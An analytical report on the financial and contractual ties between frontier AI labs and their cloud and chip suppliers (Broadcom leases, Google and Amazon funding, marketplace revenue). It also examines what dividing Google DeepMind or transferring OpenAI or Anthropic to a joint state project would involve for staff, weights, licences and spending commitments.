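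The $110.0 billion for Amazon is a minimum, while the $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI is a maximum. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can give notice once the initial periods of their agreements are over, so the agreements could end in about April and June 2027. Anthropic would then pay only a small part of the $120.5 billion.

The notice clause is the same for both sides, but which side it favors depends on the market for chips. While accelerators are scarce, SpaceX could probably find another tenant quickly, and Anthropic would most likely have to pay short-term prices for replacements. SpaceX therefore benefits more from the clause for now, even though it gets so much of its revenue from Anthropic. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a lower rent.

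### How Broadcom's leases and notes work

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, now also leases equipment to Anthropic, lends it money and owns shares in it. The leases total $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

In one deal, a special purpose vehicle will use $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and will lease them to Anthropic, with the first deliveries in 2027 (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). The vehicle is a company that exists only to hold this equipment and the debt that pays for it.

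Under the lease that the notes cover, an Anthropic subsidiary then owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. The subsidiary can pay in cash, or Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note for the amount, in effect borrowing the fee from Broadcom. Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of these notes, equal to about a quarter of all its leases with Anthropic. Anthropic can't draw any of this credit as cash, so it can't use it to pay staff or rent machines from another supplier.

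These notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a note for $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher one. Anthropic can therefore use the chips well before it pays for them, which suits a company with fast-growing revenue, but each deferred payment makes a later one larger.

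Broadcom also takes considerable risk. Some of the special purpose vehicle's lenders are senior, meaning they have the first claim on the equipment. Broadcom has promised support equal to those lenders' share of the financing in case the chips turn out to be worth less than the deal assumes. If Anthropic failed and old accelerators sold for very little, Broadcom could lose money as guarantor, lender and shareholder at the same time.

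Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the Broadcom loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), which cites Reuters. One possible conflict is that Broadcom would benefit as a shareholder if Anthropic found cheaper chips elsewhere, but would lose business as Anthropic's lessor.

### Funding that depends on targets

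Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money that it can draw only under certain conditions. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Google can defer the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses a target, and access also depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's computing agreements with third parties. Anthropic told investors that it had always exceeded the revenue targets so far, but it blacked them out in the published contract. The agreement also reduces the $20 billion by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering. Google bought about $10 billion of shares that way, so probably only about $10 billion of the commitment is left.

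Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same preferred stock in April and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. This is another case of circular spending, because Amazon's money arrives along with its computing capacity. The offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's July report to regulators, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the listing counts as one, the offer lasts until about May 2029. After the listing, Amazon receives shares for what it pays in, up to its cap, and interest-free notes for anything above it.

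When Amazon's older notes fall due, Amazon can also choose to recover the debt by set-off, which means keeping money it owes Anthropic. If Anthropic owed $5 billion on the notes and Amazon owed Anthropic $3 billion under their commercial agreements, Amazon could keep the $3 billion and ask for the other $2 billion. It wouldn't have to compete with other creditors for the $3 billion it kept.

At the current share price, Amazon's notes are worth far more as stock than as cash, so Amazon would have little reason to ask for repayment. Anthropic's shares would have to fall by about 95% before repayment was worth more. But Anthropic would then badly need any money coming in from Amazon, and Amazon could withhold it without a vote or a court order.

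The targets bind Anthropic much less than they did when the companies agreed on them. The listing and the sale to suppliers added nearly $118 billion, before fees, to the roughly $131 billion that Anthropic already had. Google and Amazon may still provide some $25 billion, which is about a tenth of that total. Anthropic could probably forgo the whole $25 billion for a year or two without changing its plans much, if its revenue holds up.

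### Selling through competitors' clouds

The marketplaces would be much harder to replace. They accounted for 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $14.6 billion. Rijo described the share as nearly half, based on the October filing, which covered results only to June. If both figures measure the same thing, Anthropic's direct sales grew faster than its marketplace sales over the summer.

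Anthropic makes its own contracts with customers who buy through a cloud, so it could contact them if the cloud removed it from its marketplace. It would be in a worse position if it sold wholesale to Amazon and never learned who uses Claude. Customers would still have to set up a new account and get a new supplier approved, and some would choose another model that their cloud already offers. The clouds' fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. That increase alone is more than Anthropic spent on computing to serve its customers in the same months.

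Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". These companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their own platforms, and may learn things about its operations that help them compete. Google and Amazon sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to many of the same businesses as Anthropic.

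Anthropic says in the prospectus that the clouds might give competitors priority in computing, including some they have invested in. Amazon and Microsoft both back OpenAI, so two of Anthropic's three main clouds have a financial reason to help its closest rival.

### Do investors without votes have influence?

The argument that Anthropic isn't bound to its suppliers is stronger than it may seem. Amazon and Google can't elect a director, remove the chief executive or block a merger by voting against it, and the founders would outvote them even if they could vote. Anthropic can also play its suppliers off against each other, and it has plenty of cash.

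Amazon would hurt itself by treating Anthropic badly. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its shares and notes in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon over ten years. A 10% fall in that value would cost Amazon about $24 billion, or more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments.

But Amazon and Google still have power over Anthropic even if they would rather not use it, and the contracts leave several decisions to them. Google can defer funding if revenue falls short. Amazon can set off its loans and decide whether to waive its cap. Both can decide how much capacity to offer beyond what they have already promised, and at what price. This last decision is probably the most important, because Anthropic expects to need more computing than it has ordered, and few companies can supply it on that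 scale.

The investors' influence depends on the decision. If the Trust wanted to appoint a director whom Amazon disliked, Amazon could do very little to stop it. If Anthropic wanted to remove Claude from Google's cloud, Google couldn't use its shares to prevent this, but Anthropic would risk part of its revenue and damage its relations with a supplier to which it owes at least $121.3 billion.

A decision to hold back a powerful new model for six months on safety grounds is a harder case. No outside investor could overrule it, but Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon a combined average of about $27 billion a year while it gave up sales and perhaps missed Google's revenue targets. Anthropic told investors that it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. This pressure comes from the bills and would be the same if neither company owned any shares in Anthropic. Anthropic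 also faces pressure from competition, as would a lab with no debts. Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out slowing down alone because rivals would overtake Anthropic.

Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares give them no control over Anthropic's board, but both companies can still affect its business. The filings show that they could put pressure on Anthropic, but not that either has done so. Buying out their shares would remove a conflict of interest but little of this power. How a new owner of Anthropic would affect the contracts depends on their change-of-control terms.

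The lack of a vote also limits what the public can learn. Cape Fear Advisors points out that US rules define a company's principal shareholders and related parties largely by voting stock, so the prospectus sections on those groups don't cover Amazon and Google. It counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and both companies named each other in their filings in only four of them. Alphabet refers to Anthropic as "a private company". Akamai, a cloud and network company, disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't attribute to Akamai by name. A government that wanted a full list of the contracts to be unwound in a separation would have to get it from Anthropic.

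## What would have to be divided to take Google DeepMind out of Alphabet?

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, pays its staff and supplies its machines, so anyone separating the lab would first have to decide which people and assets belong to it. Microsoft and OpenAI could loosen their ties by amending a contract because they were already two companies.

Alphabet could approve a carve-out without asking an outside strategic investor, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the shareholders' votes. But Alphabet's lawyers would have to write from scratch the kind of terms that OpenAI and Microsoft worked out over seven years, including the licence and the price of computing. They would also be writing for both sides, unless the lab had its own board and advisers before the talks began.

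### How Google absorbed DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the lab's technology, but it never made the members' names public. DeepMind stayed in London and did research, mostly leaving products to others. In 2015 Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under Alphabet, and DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reportedly asked to make the lab a separate company within the group. Google's self-driving car project became one soon afterwards, under the name Waymo, but Alphabet's executives refused to do the same for DeepMind. They reportedly argued that AI was too strategic, and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, would have only one customer, Google.

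DeepMind's leaders kept trying to gain independence, and in 2017 they reportedly told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The founders reportedly thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

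Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Singh reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google was covering its large losses. Alphabet's reasons for refusing in 2021 are less clear than those from 2015. Since then, the objection about customers has become weaker, because businesses and developers outside Alphabet now pay to use Gemini, but the strategic objection has become much stronger.

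In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research team in the United States. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted a single team "backed by the computational resources of Google". A year later he moved all the other teams that build AI models into Google DeepMind, according to *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024). The Gemini app team followed later in 2024, as Google announced in *The AI opportunity*. Alphabet can no longer undo its 2014 purchase of DeepMind by selling what it bought, because many of the people who build Gemini joined Google and never worked for the old DeepMind.

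In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, according to Pichai and Hassabis's messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Kavukcuoglu also remains Google's chief AI architect. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that Google created that job to embed Gemini across its products. The person who runs the lab is therefore also responsible for connecting it to the rest of the company.

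Google disputes that DeepMind has lost its independence. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Google spokesperson said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, while three DeepMind engineers described a lab that Google was partly absorbing. Both accounts could be true, since researchers can choose their own projects even in a lab that could not operate alone. Cai also reports that Google was moving several nontechnical teams out of DeepMind and into its corporate structure. If those teams include finance, legal or recruitment staff, a separated DeepMind would have to replace them or buy their work from Google as transitional services.

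### The company that bears DeepMind's name

A government that bought DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that bears the lab's name, would get very little of the lab. Alphabet owns the company through DeepMind Holdings Limited, which Companies House, the UK company register, has listed as its controlling owner since November 2019. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, other Alphabet companies directly employ the whole workforce. DeepMind Technologies had £1.3 million of fixed assets, of which only £176,000 was tangible property such as equipment. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in the year, or about 0.84 megawatts on average, while Anthropic expects about 6,000 times as much capacity from Amazon alone.

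All of the company's £1,325 million of revenue came from research for the rest of the group, which it charges for with a margin on top. Other Alphabet companies charge it for payroll and administration, and Google promises to support it financially. The 2023 merger with Google Brain put Hassabis in charge of most of Google's AI research, but the company's directors say it "had no impact on the operations of the company".

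DeepMind Technologies' accounts don't make clear who owns its inventions. The company records research as an expense, so its balance sheet gives no value for models or code. In contract research of this kind, the customer often owns the results. If that is true here, another Alphabet company already owns much of what a buyer would want. The service agreements set out who owns the results, but Alphabet has not published them.

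### Dividing the lab item by item

A workable carve-out would therefore have to list the assets the new lab gets, whichever Alphabet company owns them now. The table gives one plausible division.

| Item | What the lab could take | What Google could keep | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers and engineers who agree to move | Product, chip and cloud engineers | Some people work on both sides |
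| Weights | A full copy | A copy under licence, or none | Nobody can easily prove that Google has deleted every copy |
| Code | A copy of the training and serving code | The original | The code relies on Google's internal tools |
| Patents | Patents on the lab's own research | The rest | Each side needs a licence to the other's patents |
| Data from Google products | Whatever users and contracts allow | The live data | The data keeps changing, and much of it is personal |
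| TPU designs | Nothing | All of them | The lab still needs the chips |
| Clusters and shared software | Access under a contract | All of them | Google also decides who else gets capacity |
| Gemini app | The whole app | Or Google keeps it | It depends on Google accounts and Android |
| Gemini in Search, Android and Workspace | A licence fee | The products, with a licence back | Google would want future models too |
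| Gemini on Google Cloud | The right to sell on any cloud | A right to resell | Customers signed their contracts with Google |

**Staff.** Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind*, with research centres in Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. In Britain, employees generally move with a business to its new owner on their existing terms, though each can refuse. In California, the lab would have to make new job offers. It would also have to replace the Alphabet shares staff would give up by leaving, and a government-owned lab might have no shares to offer.

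Keeping staff could be expensive. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues were leaving for labs that were about to list their shares, hoping to get rich. Others might welcome a public project. UK staff who are trying to unionise want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to MoneyAM. Their union and Google have already clashed over which employees belong in the bargaining unit. A carve-out would raise a similar dispute over who belongs to the lab as a whole, and far more money would be at stake.

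**Weights and code.** The lab and Google could each keep a complete set of weights, since copying them is easy. Separation would be harder if the states behind a joint project wanted only one set to exist. Google would then have to delete its copies from every data centre, backup and product, and inspectors couldn't verify much of the deletion. Some copies may also be outside Google. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. If those networks hold the weights, an international project probably couldn't inspect them.

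Code is as easy to copy as model weights, but DeepMind's may not work outside Google. Google has published JAX, the programming library its researchers use to train models, but keeps private many of the tools that run large training jobs. DeepMind would need a licence to those tools, or time to write replacements, even before it tried to move its software off TPUs.

Google and a separate DeepMind could not each fully own the same patent. Google holds a patent on the Transformer, the network design behind Gemini and most other language models, which Google researchers developed before the merger. Companies usually handle this with a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents, and these two could agree on one fairly quickly. TPU designs would almost certainly stay with Google, which uses the chips across its business and rents them to other labs.

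**Data.** Google has confirmed that it trains models on some YouTube videos. YouTube's terms with uploaders may not allow it to share the videos with an unrelated company, and privacy law would restrict the transfer of search histories or emails. The lab would still benefit from any such data already used to train its models, but it would lose access to new data unless it paid for it as an outsider.

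**Clusters.** Google's managers now decide how many TPUs the lab gets. Cai reports tension between DeepMind and Google's cloud division over the limited supply, and says cloud executives expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. After a carve-out, DeepMind would need a contract for TPUs and would have to compete for them with Anthropic, in which Google owns shares. It might end up with fewer chips than it has now.

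A small departure from Google in August 2026 suggests how quickly a group that leaves can form a new tie to the company. Four well-known engineers, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to set up a research company called Discovery Loop. Google became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026). The founders presumably wanted both funding and computing power, and a carved-out DeepMind would need far more of each.

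**Products.** The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, and its team already belongs to the lab. If the app left with the lab, the lab would have its own customers and income. It would also compete directly with Google Search, so Alphabet would resist losing the app. States developing frontier AI in a joint project may have little interest in running a consumer chatbot.

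Google Cloud is probably the easiest product to settle, because it already sells Claude and could sell Gemini on similar terms. Android is harder, because some phones run small Gemini models on the device, and Google would need permission to keep distributing those models' weights to phone makers. In Workspace, Google's office software, Gemini works with customers' emails and documents, so Google would want to run the model on its own machines and keep the lab from seeing the text.

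### A worked example: Gemini in Search

Google uses Gemini to write AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and to run AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Hassabis told staff that the lab had become "the AI engine room of Google". If the lab left Alphabet, Search would still need a model for these features from the first day.

Google could switch to another company's model, such as Claude, but it would have to adapt the replacement and test it on a very large number of queries. It could also send each query to DeepMind through an API, but DeepMind would then see what people search for and could cut off Search's access. Since DeepMind would have no data centres, it would probably have to rent Google's machines to answer Google's queries. Google would therefore have good reason to insist on a licence to run its own copy of DeepMind's weights.

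Besides the right to run the model, Google would need the serving code and the right to fine-tune Gemini for Search. It already trains Gemini separately for Search. In a US antitrust trial in May 2025, Eli Collins, a Google DeepMind vice president, confirmed that the search division could train the model on web pages whose publishers had opted out of DeepMind's AI training. Google would presumably want to continue this training without sending those pages, or the resulting weights, to the lab.

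The hardest term to settle would be how long the lab must keep supplying Google with new models. A licence to the models that existed at separation would keep Search running, but its answers would gradually fall behind those of rivals with newer models. Google would therefore ask for every new model for perhaps five or ten years. The lab would struggle to refuse, because it would need Google's TPUs immediately and have few other ways to pay for them.

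Suppose, using invented figures, that the lab pays Google $15 billion a year for TPUs and Google pays the lab $10 billion a year to license its models. The licence would cover two-thirds of the lab's computing bill, leaving the lab to pay a net $5 billion. In a dispute, Google could stop the lab's training within days by cutting off its machines. The lab could only withhold its next model, and Search would keep using the current one. Google would therefore have the stronger position even if it sold all its shares in the lab.

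This is close to Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a fixed-term licence to run and adapt the models and OpenAI has placed a large cloud order with Microsoft. Google might also want shares as part of the price, like those Microsoft holds in OpenAI. Google's position would be stronger than Microsoft's in one respect, because it would already know how the lab trained Gemini, whereas the October 2025 agreement limited how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's research methods. Google would keep the training records unless the separation agreement required it to hand them over, and some of the people who did the work would stay. With its own chips and data centres, it could start training a successor straight away.

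A competition authority may find this acceptable. If the licence were non-exclusive, other search engines could buy access to Gemini too, and the lab could sell through Amazon or Microsoft. The authority might even want Google to build a new model, because that would add a competitor.

This would be a serious problem for a joint international project, because the states would have taken over a lab and left its former parent with the weights, know-how and machines to run a second one. The project could instead license only smaller models, such as Google's Flash series, and keep its most capable models to itself. Smaller models suit Search, which has to answer a huge number of queries quickly and cheaply. But because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, the project would have to keep producing new small models for Google.

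A narrower licence also wouldn't stop Google from training a large model of its own. A carve-out agreement could set compute thresholds for Google, like those OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025. But a limit that covered only models built with the lab's technology would be hard to enforce against Google, which developed that technology. The states would probably need a law that covered all frontier training by Google and its competitors.

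### xAI and Meta

Other integrated labs would raise many of the same problems. xAI, which makes Grok, was a separate company until it became part of SpaceX in February 2026. It had built large data centres in Memphis, so SpaceX could in principle spin off the lab and its machines together, which Alphabet couldn't easily do. It is now less clear which machines would go with the lab, because Anthropic rents much of that capacity and SpaceX would want to keep the income. Grok also answers questions on X, Musk's social network, so X would need a licence if the lab were spun off without X.

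Meta built its lab inside the company and puts its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. As with Google DeepMind, a carve-out would have to separate staff whom Meta pays partly in its own shares, training data from Meta's users, and models inside products that Meta would keep. Meta buys most of its training chips from outside suppliers, so a departing lab could order the same kind if it had the money and could find any for sale. Google DeepMind would have a harder time, because Alphabet designs the chips that DeepMind's software runs on and would be renting them to DeepMind's rivals.

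## What happens to licences, shares and spending commitments when a lab changes owner?

When a lab changes owner, the effect on its contracts with cloud companies depends largely on how the lawyers arrange the transfer. The contracts can carry on as before, or the lab can pass everything valuable to a new company and leave the contracts with the old one. Handing contractual rights to someone else is called assignment, and many contracts forbid it without the other side's consent. A change-of-control clause applies when the same company remains the party but gets a new controlling owner. The clause may let the other side end the contract, demand early repayment of a loan or insist on new terms.

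### Three ways to transfer a lab

If a joint international project bought all of a lab's shares, the lab would legally remain the same company, with the same contracts and debts. A buyer that can't persuade every shareholder to sell usually proposes a merger, which binds the minority once the board and enough shareholders approve it. In a reverse triangular merger, the buyer sets up a subsidiary and merges it into the lab, which survives with a new parent, whereas in a forward merger the lab ceases to exist as a company.

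BioVeris, a diagnostics company, had an agreement that barred the parties from assigning it "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent. When Roche, a Swiss drug company, bought BioVeris through a reverse triangular merger, the other parties to the agreement sued. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Roche in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (2013). Gallardo (2013) explains in *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* that state law transfers the rights of companies that disappear in a merger to the company that survives. BioVeris survived, so its rights were never transferred. According to Kaduboski (2013), in *Delaware Clarifies Impact of Common Merger Structure on Contractual Anti-Assignment Clauses*, the court noted that the plaintiffs could have negotiated a change-of-control clause.

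Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In 1991 a federal court in California held that a reverse triangular merger breached the no-assignment clause in an Oracle software licence, and a federal court in New Jersey took the same view in 2012. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco, and their contracts may fall under the law of Delaware, California or another state. A careful buyer would ask for the licensor's consent under any licence the lab couldn't work without.

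To control Anthropic, a buyer of all its ordinary shares would still need the founders' controlling Class F share and some agreement with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A buyer seeking control of OpenAI would need its nonprofit foundation to agree to give up control.

A buyer of assets can choose what it wants and leave the rest, including most debts, with the seller. Contracts don't transfer automatically, so the seller has to assign each one, usually with the other party's consent. The seller must also sign a written document to transfer any copyright. If a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence doesn't mention assignment, US courts generally won't let the holder transfer it without the licensor's consent. Separating Google DeepMind would have to start with an asset transfer, because buying any single company's shares would not bring the whole lab.

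The option that transfers the least moves only the staff and a copy of the model to a new organisation. Microsoft did something close to this in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up, and licensed its models. The old lab continues to exist and keeps its contracts, shareholders and bills. The new organisation would start with no computing contracts. It needs the old lab's permission to use the weights and trade secrets, and each employee has to accept a new job.

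| | Buying the shares | Buying the assets | Moving people and a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts that follow automatically | Nearly all | Few or none | None |
| Consent needed | Wherever a change-of-control clause requires it, and perhaps for some software licences | For most contracts that the buyer wants | From the lab and each employee, and from any partner whose rights restrict the copy |
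| Effect of a change-of-control clause | The other side may end or reopen the contract | Similar, if the clause also covers a sale of most assets | Usually none |
| Spending commitments | Remain with the lab, under its new owner | Remain with the seller, unless the buyer takes them over | Remain with the old lab |

Bankruptcy makes an asset purchase easier because Section 365 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lets a bankrupt company assign a contract despite a clause that forbids it, if the buyer gives adequate assurance that it will perform. The section excludes contracts that other law makes non-assignable, including many patent and copyright licences, and promises to lend the company money or buy its securities. Google's and Amazon's undrawn funding for Anthropic would probably fall under the second exclusion, so a buyer in bankruptcy could take over the computing contracts but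 not the money meant to help pay for them.

A bankrupt lab might lose the licences it holds from others. *Monopoly Meets Marketplace* (Singer, 2026) describes two tests that courts apply. Under one, the licensor can block the bankrupt company from keeping a licence, even though the licensor could not have backed out before the bankruptcy. Under the other, the licensor can do so only if it would actually have to deal with someone new. If a carved-out DeepMind licensed patents and software tools from Google and later went bankrupt, the choice of test could decide whether it kept those licences.

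### What Anthropic's exhibits leave open

Anthropic's exhibits leave out its main cloud contracts. The prospectus summary that Zinner reports doesn't make clear whether a change of owner would let a supplier end its contract or require the supplier's consent.

Anthropic filed five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom and Google, along with a credit agreement and a chip lease. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including the price of each pod of chips, the capacity units that Amazon's funding depends on and several conversion prices. US rules allow a company to withhold such details if it treats them as private and they are not material. A supplier's veto over the sale of Anthropic would be hard to call immaterial, so any such veto in these agreements is probably still visible. The missing conversion prices could, however,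 prevent an outsider from calculating exactly how many shares a buyer would have to pay for.

The definition of control would matter more at Anthropic than at most companies. If the founders passed their Class F share to a joint project, control would change even though Amazon, Google and the public kept all their stock. A clause that applied when someone acquired most of the votes would cover this transfer, but one based on acquiring most of the company's economic value would not.

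A change-of-control clause also lets its holder choose whether to reopen the contract. If Amazon had such a clause and a joint project took over Anthropic, Amazon could demand a higher price if accelerators were scarce, or keep the contract and collect the minimum payment if they were plentiful. Anthropic would have a similar right to leave only if the contract gave it one.

### Why a licence usually survives a sale

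A lab can sell only the rights it has, so if it has already licensed a model to Microsoft, that licence still applies after the lab sells the model to someone else. Under section 205(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2011), a non-exclusive copyright licence prevails over a later sale of the copyright if the owner or the owner's agent signed it in writing before the sale. The licensee doesn't have to register it.

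When Congress considered the rule, film producers objected that a licence missing from public records might drastically reduce a copyright's value. The House committee thought that requiring people to record every non-exclusive licence would be too burdensome. A buyer of a lab therefore has to rely on the lab's own list of licences, and on a promise of compensation if the list is incomplete.

Copyright covers the code that trains and runs a model, as long as people wrote enough of it. It is less clear whether copyright covers weights, because an automated process produces them. To protect weights and unpublished training methods, labs rely heavily on trade secrets, meaning information that has value because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade-secret law has no equivalent of section 205(e), but a licensee can usually keep using existing secrets after a sale, because using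 a secret with the owner's permission is not stealing it, and the buyer gets the secret from an owner who has already given that permission.

The difference matters for anything new. A promise to hand over next year's model or explain next year's training method is a contractual duty. It binds the lab that made it, but it binds a buyer of the lab's assets only if the buyer takes over the contract. Secrets are also harder to take back than copyright licences, because engineers who have learned a method will still know it.

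Bankruptcy wouldn't remove the licence either. A bankrupt company can reject a contract, which counts as breaking it, but section 365(n) lets the holder of a licence to the company's intellectual property either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term. If it keeps them, it must go on paying royalties and gives up any right to deduct what the bankrupt company owes it under that contract. When the U.S. Congress passed this protection in 1988, it defined intellectual property to include trade secrets and copyright works.

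If a lab rejects a licence in bankruptcy, the licensee keeps its rights only "as such rights existed immediately before the case commenced". It can demand any material that the contract entitles it to and the lab already holds, but it generally can't make the lab keep working for it. The lab would probably not have to deliver models it trained afterwards.

### OpenAI passes to a new owner in 2029

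Suppose a joint project takes over OpenAI on 1 January 2029, while Microsoft's non-exclusive licence runs through 2032. Suppose also that OpenAI finishes one major model a year and Microsoft already has the 2028 model.

If the project buys OpenAI's shares, Microsoft's licence continues. Microsoft could also expect the models from 2029 through 2032, and could run them on its own machines and sell access to them. The states would own the lab but would have to supply a private company with its output for those four years. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to the agreed cap, and would still be committed to the rest of its $250 billion Azure order.

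The project might try to train its new models in a sister organisation, so that OpenAI has nothing to deliver. Whether this worked would depend on how the contract defines OpenAI's models and whether it covers affiliated organisations, and the companies have not published those terms. Microsoft would argue that the project was evading the licence. Keeping the best models for internal use might be a safer way to narrow the licence. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to such models ran to the end of 2030 at the latest, but it isn't clear whether that provision survived the 2026 amendment.

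An asset purchase would give the project a stronger argument. Microsoft would keep the 2028 model through 2032, but the project wouldn't owe Microsoft any new models unless it had taken over OpenAI's contract. OpenAI would still exist, with money from the sale and few other assets, but it could no longer keep its promise to Microsoft. If Microsoft hadn't agreed to the sale, it could sue OpenAI for breach and the project for causing the breach, though the project might win. Microsoft might also ask a court to stop the sale beforehand.

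If only the staff and a copy of the model moved, OpenAI could keep its contract with Microsoft but would soon have little to deliver. Microsoft's licence would probably not cover a model that the project trained from scratch, but Microsoft could more easily claim one developed from OpenAI's 2028 weights, especially if the licence covered improvements. OpenAI would also need to check that it could give the project a copy. The April 2026 amendment helps because it lets OpenAI license its technology to others.

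In every version, Microsoft has a working copy of a frontier model on the day the states take over, and the states can change that only if Microsoft agrees.

### Four remedies for the licence

In a buyout, Microsoft would give up its rights in return for a payment. OpenAI would no longer have to deliver new models, but Microsoft would need time to replace the existing ones in Copilot and Azure, so it would probably ask to keep using them for a year or two. The buyout wouldn't remove the copies already on Microsoft's computers, so the parties would have to agree separately on what happens to them.

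Limits on use would be less disruptive, and customers would barely notice them. Microsoft could keep running the models for its office software and existing cloud customers, but could not use them for AI research or to train competing models. The project would have trouble enforcing these limits because Microsoft would run the models in its own data centres, and answering a customer's question looks much like generating training data for another model. Inspectors would need access to Microsoft's training records as well as its copies of OpenAI's weights. This remedy would probably satisfy a competition authority more easily than a group of states worried about who can develop advanced AI.

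The parties could instead freeze the licence on 1 January 2029. Microsoft would keep the 2028 model but receive nothing newer. The model would quickly lose commercial value as competitors improved, and the project could check the freeze itself by controlling what it sends out. But a freeze wouldn't make the 2028 model less capable. If that model could already help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, it could still do so in 2032. Microsoft could also fine-tune it, or collect answers from the project's later models if the project sold access to them.

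Deletion under audit would be the most far-reaching option. Microsoft would list every copy of OpenAI's weights, including backups and versions adapted for particular customers, and outside auditors would check its storage systems and access logs before and after deletion. The auditors could find copies that Microsoft had overlooked, but they could not prove that none remained. Deletion would be easier if Microsoft had always encrypted the stored weights and kept the keys in a few secure devices, since destroying the keys would make every encrypted copy useless, but the parties would have to arrange this years in advance. They would also have to decide whether a smaller model that Microsoft had trained on OpenAI's outputs counted as a copy.

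Microsoft might refuse to delete the models if its products still depended on them and it didn't trust the project to keep supplying them. A neutral company could hold an encrypted copy and release it to Microsoft only if the project stopped supplying the models. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022), a chapter in a textbook on intellectual property licensing, discusses this kind of arrangement, called technology escrow, as protection against a licensor's bankruptcy. Escrow would reduce the number of organisations that could run the model, but it would mean keeping one more copy.

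A freeze with limits on use seems the most realistic combination for an agreed transfer, because Microsoft could keep its products running and the project would have sole use of its own new models. If the states also wanted to be the only holders of the 2028 model, they would need a buyout and deletion, and would have to accept some uncertainty about hidden copies. They would have the most leverage before the sale, because Microsoft would also be selling its shares in OpenAI and the project could make changes to the licence a condition of buying them.

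### What a new owner could do about the spending commitments

Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft totalled $276.2 billion in November 2026. If these were spread evenly over each contract from spring 2026, a joint project buying Anthropic's shares at the start of 2029 would find the company still owing about $185 billion: $76 billion to Google, $81 billion to Amazon and $28 billion to Microsoft. The real balance would probably be higher, because the cloud companies are still building much of the capacity and Anthropic pays only as they deliver it.

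A new owner that kept the contracts would pay about $34 billion a year until 2033, and then $11 billion a year to Amazon until 2036. This could be a good bargain for a project that wanted to train large models straight away, because it might not find the capacity elsewhere. But Anthropic ordered the capacity partly to serve paying customers. If the project stopped selling Claude and needed only 60% of the minimum, it would pay about $74 billion for computing it never used. It could try to let others use the spare capacity, if the contracts allowed that.

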